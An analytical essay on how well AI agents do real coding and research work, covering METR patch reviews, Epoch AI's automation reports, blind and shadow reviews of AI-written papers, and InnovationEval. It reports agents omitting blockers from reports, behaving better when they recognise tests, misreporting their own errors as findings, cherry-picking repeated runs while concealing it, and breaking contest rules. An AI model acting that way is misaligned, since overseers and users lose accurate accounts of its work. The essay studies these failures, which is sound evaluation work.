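A patch that nobody would merge can still save time. The original programmers took about 78 minutes per task, and METR estimated that repairing one of the agent's patches would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 if it had passed the tests. The formula *pH* − *c* assumes that the researcher throws failed work away. If she repairs it instead, she saves 78 − 42 = 36 minutes, minus the time she spends reviewing the patch and finding what is wrong. METR describes these repair times as very rough, and they were estimated by its staff rather than the projects' own programmers.

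METR (2026) repeated the comparison with more patches and better judges, using five models' attempts at 95 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of the projects reviewed the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those.

Before any adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was roughly a third to a half of the models' pass rate on the automatic tests. METR then divided the acceptance rate by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than on the tests, and about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

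The adjustment may overstate the share of good patches. It raises the raw acceptance rate of 34% to 50%, which is correct only if the maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept one bad patch in ten, and *m* is the true share of good patches, then 0.68*m* + 0.10(1 − *m*) = 0.34, which gives *m* = 41%.

Other features of the study worked against the models. Each had one attempt and got no comments from reviewers, while a human programmer usually revises a patch several times before anyone merges it. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than test scores, but it disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

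Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected valid work in one of them.

How much METR's result matters to a researcher depends on what she wants the code for. Many of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which hardly matters in a script that she will run once and delete. Others didn't fix the fault or broke something else. Those failures are dangerous in research because a script with a hidden fault can produce a wrong number that looks no different from a correct one.

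### Reports that leave out a failure

An evaluator can test whether an agent reports honestly by arranging for something to go wrong and checking whether the agent mentions it. For example, she could delete one of five data files and then ask the agent to summarise all five. She knows in advance that an honest report must mention the missing file, so she can grade the report on that point without judging the rest.

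OpenAI publishes tests of this kind when it releases a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on deceiving users, with one test about coding and another about a broken search tool. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

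Such omissions make every report without a warning harder to trust, including the accurate ones. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 20 of 100 jobs and mentions it in 18 of those 20. The researcher then gets 82 reports without a warning, and two of them (2.4%) hide a problem. If the agent does the same work but mentions only 14 of the 20 obstacles, she gets 86 reports without a warning, and six of them (7%) hide a problem.

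Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex substantially reduce the omissions, which suggests that researchers should explicitly ask for a list of everything that was missing or didn't work. The published rates may not apply to their own jobs, though. The system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may report more honestly there than in ordinary use.

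Admitting failure is also useful, but most grading gives no credit for it. In First Proof, the scaffold from Princeton labelled its proof about Möbius bands as partial, and the referees rejected it. They also rejected the proof that rested on a false lemma. Both count the same in the results, although a researcher would have lost only a few minutes on the first and might have lost days on the second.

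### Human and model graders

Expert judgment is the usual standard for rigour, but experts can disagree with earlier judgments. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Yet they rated around 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready to merge. Experts seem to agree more on whether work is nearly right than on whether it is good enough. Some of the disagreement may come from the study's design, since the patches were old and the usual automatic checks were missing.

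AI models were poor graders in early 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9. The better grader, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured the work of OpenAI's models. By 2026 the best models graded olympiad proofs almost as well as people. GPT-5.4's marks for three models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad were all within one percentage point of the final marks.

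Weaker graders were still too generous, mostly towards bad proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave GPT-5.4 95%, which matched the final mark, but it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a mark of 66% when the final mark was 47%. It ranked the models in the right order but shrank the gap between best and worst from 48 points to 29. People set the final marks by correcting the ones the grading models gave, so the two sets may agree more than they would if people had marked independently.

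It is doubtful how far this carries over to research. Olympiad graders can work from a known solution and a detailed marking scheme, which referees of new mathematics don't have. False-statement tests are easier to automate, because the grader only has to check whether the model tried to prove the statement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from users' reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, model graders become less reliable as the models they grade improve.

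### Whether rigour changes the ranking

If rigour tests ranked models in the same order as reasoning tests, a researcher choosing between models could skip the rigour tests, which are expensive to grade. Across the seven models in *Beyond Benchmarks*, scores on final-answer contests have a rank correlation of 0.86 with scores on olympiad proofs and 0.75 with scores on BrokenArXiv. Both figures are at least as high as the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks in general. But seven models are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard approximation, the true correlation with BrokenArXiv could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.95.

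The gaps between models change more from one test to another than their order does. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 by three and a half points on final answers but trailed it by about 21 points on both olympiad proofs and false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth of seven models on final answers and last on false statements. Similarly, in BrokenMath, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved the third-largest share of the original problems but accepted more false problems than any other model.

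OpenAI's models were more rigorous than Anthropic's in mathematics, but METR found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially worse than that of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three models passed the automatic tests on similar numbers of METR's 95 tasks, with 61 for GPT-5, 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rigour in proofs may therefore be a poor guide for researchers choosing a model to write clean code.

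This evidence is thin. The comparisons cover seven, ten and five models, all older than GPT-6 Astra, and the code study and MathArena tested different models. The comparisons give good reason to doubt that a reasoning score shows how far to trust a model's work, but they are too few to estimate how often the more rigorous of two leading models would have the lower reasoning score.

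## Grading models on a research organisation's own work

The most direct way to test whether a model's work is good enough to use is to give it a job an organisation needs done and have the people who normally do that job judge the result. Epoch AI did this with its own work three times in 2026. It also publishes the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so its results show how well a model's benchmark rank matches its grades on real research tasks.

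### Three tasks in February

Anson Ho, who led the paper behind the ECI, began by trying to hand over three of his own tasks to AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that a benchmark needs tidy tasks with clear endpoints if it has to run quickly and often, and that Ho was willing to give up some rigour and convenience to test real tasks. He picked tasks he expected to be fairly hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each getting an agent to do it, and asked whether he would use the result.

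In one task, Claude Code had to rebuild the interactive web page for GATE, an economic model of AI automation with more than forty parameters. It had the paper, the original page and a description of every graph. The website it made worked, and a visitor who only clicked through it might have thought it was finished. But many of its predictions were far from the official ones, including much lower growth in world output.

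In another, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using survey results that Ho supplied. The first draft had no graphs, skipped some of the survey questions and gave reasons for the forecasters' errors that Ho could find no support for. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, much as his colleagues do for him. Some problems went away but new ones appeared, and he decided he would rather start from scratch. Delegating the article therefore took up his time without saving any.

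The last task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude's browser extension could barely copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, moved the main text across but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

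Ho also forecast when an AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

A rough calculation supports his date for publishing. METR's time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, so a five-hour headline horizon would mean 3 to 7.5 minutes on these tasks. Reaching two hours would take 4 to 5.3 more doublings, which at about two a year puts it between early and late 2028.

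Computer use may have improved faster than this. Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that they play by clicking on the screen. In October it reported that, in six months, the best models had gone from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

### The Automation Reports

Ho's test covered one person's work, and he was the only judge. Epoch AI expanded it into the Epoch Automation Reports, first published on October 8. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham tested six models on 11 tasks based on Epoch AI's regular work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design.

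Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context that a new employee would get. It had to find what it needed in that material, whereas a GDPval prompt supplies the full context. It had one attempt at each task, without human help such as the two rounds of comments that Ho had given Claude.

According to Epoch AI's profile page for Kelly Hong, the grading was manual and followed the organisation's own standards. Each task's rubric lists the points on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% means the output met 65% of these points, and that at 100% Epoch AI would be content to automate the task.

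The November report also used a lower standard, the level that Epoch AI expects of a contractor. An organisation normally reviews a contractor's work before using it, so replacing the contractor with a model that works at the same level saves the contractor's fee and adds no new checking. A model can therefore be worth using at this level even though it can't be left to work alone.

### The token budget in the pilot experiment

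One of the October tasks included a pilot experiment, a small trial that shows whether a larger study is likely to work. GPT-6 Astra had to run other models and interpret the results. Each run needed a token limit. Reasoning models use many tokens before they answer, and they return no answer if they reach the limit first.

Astra set the limit too low in its pilot, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Any researcher could make this mistake, and pilots are meant to catch it. But Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, rather than as a result of its own settings.

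Suppose two models would each answer 60% of the questions correctly if no run hit the output limit. One writes briefly and hits the limit on 4% of its runs, while the other reasons at length and hits it on 40%. Those runs return no answer, so 22% of all runs are empty. If the limit affects easy and hard questions equally often and empty runs count as wrong, the first model scores 58% and the second 36%. The pilot would then show a gap of about 22 points between two equally good models, and a team might spend months trying to explain it.

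Astra's error is easy to find for someone who suspects it. The empty runs would all have stopped at the limit, and repeating a few of them with a much larger budget would show whether the limit was the cause. But a test of the code would not have caught the error, because the code could run as written and still produce misleading results.

A rubric score can also understate a mistake like this. Suppose a rubric for a pilot has ten points, including testing several models, saving the raw results, labelling the graphs and drawing a conclusion that the data support. A report with Astra's error could meet nine of the ten and still mislead its readers.

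### Results by type of task

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the October round, each averaging 65%. The leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to exercise judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

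In the design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a graphic so full of information that it was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple, clean chart. Picking up the style involves deciding what to leave out, and examples of finished graphics don't directly show that.

In November Hong tested six models again, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks they recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

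Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This may help explain why they stopped at their first attempts, since an agent that rates its own draft best has little reason to revise it. It also means Epoch AI could not safely rely on the models to do the grading, although that would make the test far cheaper to repeat.

Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the contractor standard, the best result on any of the November tasks. This is progress on a fairly long job by METR's measure, but the time horizon is a poor guide to the rest of Epoch AI's work. In February, Ho used METR's trend to forecast when an AI could rebuild his web page, and expected a horizon of about one day by the end of the year. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November, but they still couldn't complete any of Epoch AI's tasks to an employee's standard.

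Models have fully caught up on only one task. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate this step in their daily work. This success rate is good enough, probably because a person who knows the data can quickly spot a bad chart and ask for another. It would be much less useful for a pilot experiment, where finding an error may take longer than running the experiment.

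Dropping the chart task also affects how to read the results. Adding a perfect score to eleven tasks that average 65% would raise the average only to about 68%, but the number of finished tasks would go from none to one. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, a future report may again find that models finish none of the remaining tasks, even after staff have handed half of their current work to models.

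### How a model can score 65% and finish nothing

Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every October task if a person had submitted it. This is compatible with an average score of 65% because a task is finished only when the work meets every point on its rubric. If a model meets each point with probability *a*, and the points are independent, the chance that it meets all *n* of them is *a*<sup>*n*</sup>, just as for an agent that has to get every step of a long job right.

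| Share of points met | Chance of finishing a task with 10 points | Chance of finishing a task with 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

On these assumptions, a model that improves from 65% to 82% still finishes very little, while one that improves from 95% to 99% takes over much of the work. Hong and colleagues similarly expect AI to take over tasks one after another, as models reach the full standard on each. They suggest that this may be why AI has affected the economy less than people would expect from benchmark scores.

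In practice the points are unlikely to be independent. If models keep missing the same difficult points, such as whether an experiment would be informative, the average could rise to 90% without the models completing a single task.

The pass mark also makes a large difference. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes a test with 50 professional tax assignments, in which an agent passes if it earns at least 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts. Work can still pass with 5% missing, which a client might forgive if the fault is in a covering letter but not if it is in the amount of tax due.

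A model that scores 65% may also have saved much more or much less than 65% of the time. Suppose a ten-hour task has 20 points on its rubric. Thirteen of them take a person ten minutes each, and the other seven take about 67 minutes each. A model scores 65% if it meets the thirteen quick points, which leaves nearly eight hours of work, or if it meets all seven slow points and six of the quick ones, which leaves only 70 minutes. The researcher has to check the work in both cases, and she can't tell from the score how much is left to do.

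Hong and colleagues warn that the leading models may have scored much of their 65% on the easier points. If so, the remaining 35% of the points represents more than 35% of the work. Ho's experience with the article was an extreme case, since he preferred to rewrite the whole article even though the draft was readable.

### Benchmark rank and graded work

Epoch AI's figures allow a small comparison between the ECI and the grades. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record when Anthropic released it in November. The two Astra models and the two Fable models compare as follows:

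| Round | Model | ECI | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

In October the index put GPT-6 Astra three points above Fable 5.1, although the two models did equally well on Epoch AI's own work. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace, and Epoch AI's new statistical method gives a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable model. That probability refers to the general ability behind benchmark scores and doesn't account for how closely this ability matches what Epoch AI's staff do. More benchmark results could therefore push it nearer to 100% without helping Epoch AI choose which model to use.

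In November, by contrast, two models that were roughly level on the index were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's tasks. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the index score rose by eight points and the average grade by 17. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index score rose by about five points and the average grade didn't change. Unless the tasks or the grading changed between rounds, OpenAI's improvement was in abilities that Epoch AI's tasks hardly use.

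The models' different strengths could explain much of this. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks involve a lot of programming and data analysis but little advanced mathematics, so the general index probably overstated how well Astra would do on them. The November results on GDPx, SemiAnalysis's suite, fit this explanation. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. An organisation that mostly builds data tools could therefore prefer Fable without disputing that ranking.

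The newest Claude model doesn't always score highest on graded work either. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the older Claude Opus 5.5 keeps a slight edge over Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge assesses the finished product. Opus 5.5 had an index score of 169 in October, five points below Fable 5.2's. Mowshowitz also prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. However, Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which human judges grade.

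Benchmarks may still be useful for choosing between models of very different strength. The open-weight models that struggled in October also trail on benchmarks. In cybersecurity, for example, the best of them scored about the same as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. We would expect large differences in usefulness among models with nearly equal scores on the index, given the earlier calculation about leading models.

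The comparison is much stronger evidence against using the index to decide whether a model can work unsupervised, because neither leading model met the employee standard on any task. Small errors in the index could not change that conclusion.

### How far the grades can be trusted

The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is uncertain because it comes from so few tasks. If the November round had eleven tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 95% interval around the observed 17-point gap would then run from roughly zero to 34. Having only one attempt per task adds to the uncertainty, since Astra might set a sensible token budget next time. Fable 5.2 is probably the better model for this work, but a second set of tasks could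 easily halve or double its lead.

Epoch AI's work is also a narrow sample of research. Epoch AI rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them. Those ratings cover far more of the field than the eleven graded tasks, but they are opinions about what models can do, whereas Hong's team looked at what models had produced. Neither the ratings nor the graded tasks are much use for judging how well models would help a chemist, because Epoch AI has no laboratory.

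Graders who can tell which work came from a model may judge it differently. Epoch AI's staff know their own house style, so they could recognise a model's cluttered graphic even without a label. They might be harsher on a model that could replace them, or more lenient because they expected less of it. They may also mark down a good solution because they would have done the task another way. METR's blind review of software patches avoided part of this problem.

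Epoch AI's employees might not get full marks on a first attempt, just as the human programmers in METR's patch study didn't. If their first drafts met 85% of the rubric on average, Fable 5.2's 82% would be close to theirs, and the main difference would be that employees get comments and revise. Ho found in February that comments weren't enough to fix Claude Opus 4.5's article, but Fable 5.2 is a much stronger model and might make better use of them.

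A model could get full marks on every task without taking over the jobs, because people move on to whatever work remains. Ho gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, for which the staff prepare questions in advance. Even if Claude wrote better questions than they do, the host would still have to understand the guest's answer and think of a good follow-up during the conversation.

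## Giving agents open research questions

Epoch AI could write rubrics for its tasks because its staff knew what a finished chart or report should look like. In open research, nobody knows beforehand what the answer will be, or whether there is one. No program can score decisions such as what to test or when to give up on an approach, so evaluators have tried other methods. They have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, asked experts to grade an agent's paper on a question they knew well, and compared an agent's invention with a human invention the agent had never seen.

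### AI-written papers in blind review

Kirgis and colleagues describe two early cases of papers by AI systems going through blind review, in which a conference's referees don't know who wrote a paper. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

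Blind review prevents referees from marking a paper down because an AI wrote it, but its results are noisy. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, measured the noise in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

These figures can be used to estimate how much a paper's acceptance depends on luck. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and the other committee would reject half of those. The two then disagree on *a*/2 + *a*/2 = *a* of all papers, so *a* is about a quarter. An accepted paper had an even chance of being accepted by a second committee, compared with one in four in a lottery. About an eighth of all papers failed with the first committee but passed with the second, so a rejected paper had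 about a one in six chance on a second try.

A developer could exploit this by submitting several papers. If its system writes papers no better than the typical rejected one and it submits six, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − (5/6)<sup>6</sup>, or about 67%. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers is cheap and a developer can announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections. Sakana did disclose all three of its submissions, but one acceptance in three is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%. Acceptance also isn't strong evidence that a result is correct, since NeurIPS doesn't ask its referees to verify every line.

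### Two unpublished papers, graded by their authors

In a study released in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS but not yet public. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper on a conference review form. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and they wanted graders who, after months of work on the question, knew it better than a conference referee normally does.

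One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits, each controlled by a separate change to the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old, so the agent had to design an alarm that goes off for harmful changes but not harmless ones.

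Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of credit for the model, additional credit for graphics processors, and access to the web. They had five days at first, but both handed in papers that their own reviews still rated below acceptance, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also asked for a rewrite because the drafts were very hard to read.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
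|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected at least one agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The graders were also impressed by the literature reviews. They found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches, but that the agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas.

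### From good ideas to weak papers

The agent working on personality planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. After five hours, a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, and the agent dropped the other two. It chose the traits itself, including "cheerful" and "formal", and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so David Africa, who graded the paper, called the measure potentially circular.

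Both agents also rejected ideas after experiments too small to test them properly. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 24%

The result has hardly changed the odds that the idea is right, so it is a poor reason to drop it. If a larger experiment that would detect a real effect 90% of the time found nothing, the chance would fall to 4%. Because the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, dropping ideas this easily left them with the least interesting ones.

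The agent working on TabPFN tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours and rejected them all. With about 110 hours left, it began to argue that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, the grader, knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its individual findings were probably right. But he called the general conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's alternative alarm beat two published methods on artificial data, scoring 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.60 on real data.

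Kirgis and colleagues describe five kinds of failure, beginning with poor judgment about what makes a publishable paper. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. When the agents consulted outside AI reviewing tools, they gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited its approval in their final reports.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the experts later found. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response. Africa noticed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was less interesting.

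A human researcher might have started again at that point. The agents could have done so by giving the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They repeated experiments and corrected local mistakes, but neither fundamentally changed direction after the first day. The study's design may have contributed to this, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

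The agents also didn't use all the resources they had. Buntz (2026) reports in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 on the model. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from text written by humans, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon as an agent can.

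Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on but later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool available, and one agent never used it.

However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Copies of the model working as assistants invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. A researcher given one of these papers would have wasted time on a weak study but would not have been misled about its results.

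### A second model and the limits of two papers

A better model or scaffold might have avoided these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, an improvement on the earlier runs, which used mostly artificial data. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It had spent most of the money before it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale.

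The study covers only two papers. Both graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had answered the same question in their own way. Africa wrote, in a comment he said he wouldn't put in a review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. An agent could miss that point and still do good research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have published the reviews so that others can check the grading.

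No human researchers attempted the work in the same six days. The original authors had months and used far more computing power, so we can't tell whether a good doctoral student would have done better than the agents in a week. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the agents, since they left money unspent and the graders objected to their choice of experiments rather than the number. That is persuasive for these two runs, but it is hard to say how far the agents were behind human researchers without a direct comparison.

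They planned follow-ups with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, adds that the team wants to include people who disagree with it. Indirect evidence about newer models is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues supported their diagnosis with Epoch AI's board game, at which models didn't improve with practice. Later models do improve, but the newest models in Hong's November test still recycled ideas and settled for their first attempts.

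### A human method as the yardstick

Epoch AI's InnovationEval scores an agent's invention with a number instead of relying on expert graders. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe its first results. The agent has to invent a technique for post-training a language model that does better than a strong existing method. The researchers then compare its gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The first agents tested had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Their score is

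share of the human gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 53 would have achieved 30% of SDPO's gain. The final measure is fixed, as in an agent task suite, but the agent has to come up with the idea, choose experiments to test it, and recognise when it has failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the improvement within scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 got 2%, effectively no improvement.

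Both agents wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Transcripts show that the agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods were based on.

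The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved much better, although one of them also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The task may explain the difference, because a careful negative result counts as a paper in a shadow evaluation, whereas an agent in InnovationEval has to raise its score, which it can do by chance without a good idea. A researcher who gives an agent a target should therefore expect to rerun the winning method herself before believing the improvement.

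Newer models did better, but their results are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its report never mentioned SDPO, but the model had searched the provided code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These scores therefore reflect both memory and research ability, and can't show whether either model could have invented the method.

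Even so, neither model fully matched SDPO's gain, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with the idea. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding it, but someone who reads about a training method still has to get many details right before it works.

So far, InnovationEval compares agents with only one human method, SDPO, which was published because it worked. Other teams may have spent just as much on ideas that failed, so SDPO is a higher standard than a typical human attempt. The comparison also goes out of date once developers train a model on the SDPO paper, which happened before Epoch AI had finished its report.

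### Agents that beat experts on a fixed metric

Agents look much better when someone else has chosen the metric and a program can measure it quickly. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. One track fixes everything except the optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the model's weights) and a few related settings. Contestants try to reach a given accuracy in as few training steps as possible.

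Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and one running GPT-5.5 reached it in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Together the agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or repeating one method. The agents also used human contestants' ideas. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

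In August, Prime Intellect repeated the test on 18 models without internet access, as described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234, closing 8%. It used far less computing time than in May, and losing access to other people's ideas probably hurt it too. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

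Two of the models also attempted InnovationEval, and their order was reversed:

| Test | Result that counts as 100% | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | The human record | 82% | 36% |
| InnovationEval | SDPO's gain | 2% | 15% |

The percentages in the two rows aren't directly comparable, because matching the speedrun record may be easier than matching SDPO. Chance may also have affected the order, since two speedrun attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected one test more than the other. Even so, someone who had seen only the speedrun would have expected Fable 5 to do far better than 2% at inventing a training method.

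Agents did even better in a test of weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker AI model supervises the training of a stronger one. The score is 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than the weaker one and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and that nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weaker model scored 60% on a test and the stronger one was capable of 80%, the researchers' method would bring the stronger model to about 65% and the agents' method would bring it to about 79%.

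The comparison shows that agents can find much better solutions when their work is easy to score. It doesn't show that agents achieve more per hour than people, because the agents spent a total of 800 hours on this, while the two researchers spent 112 if they worked eight-hour days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical, but The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared in production.

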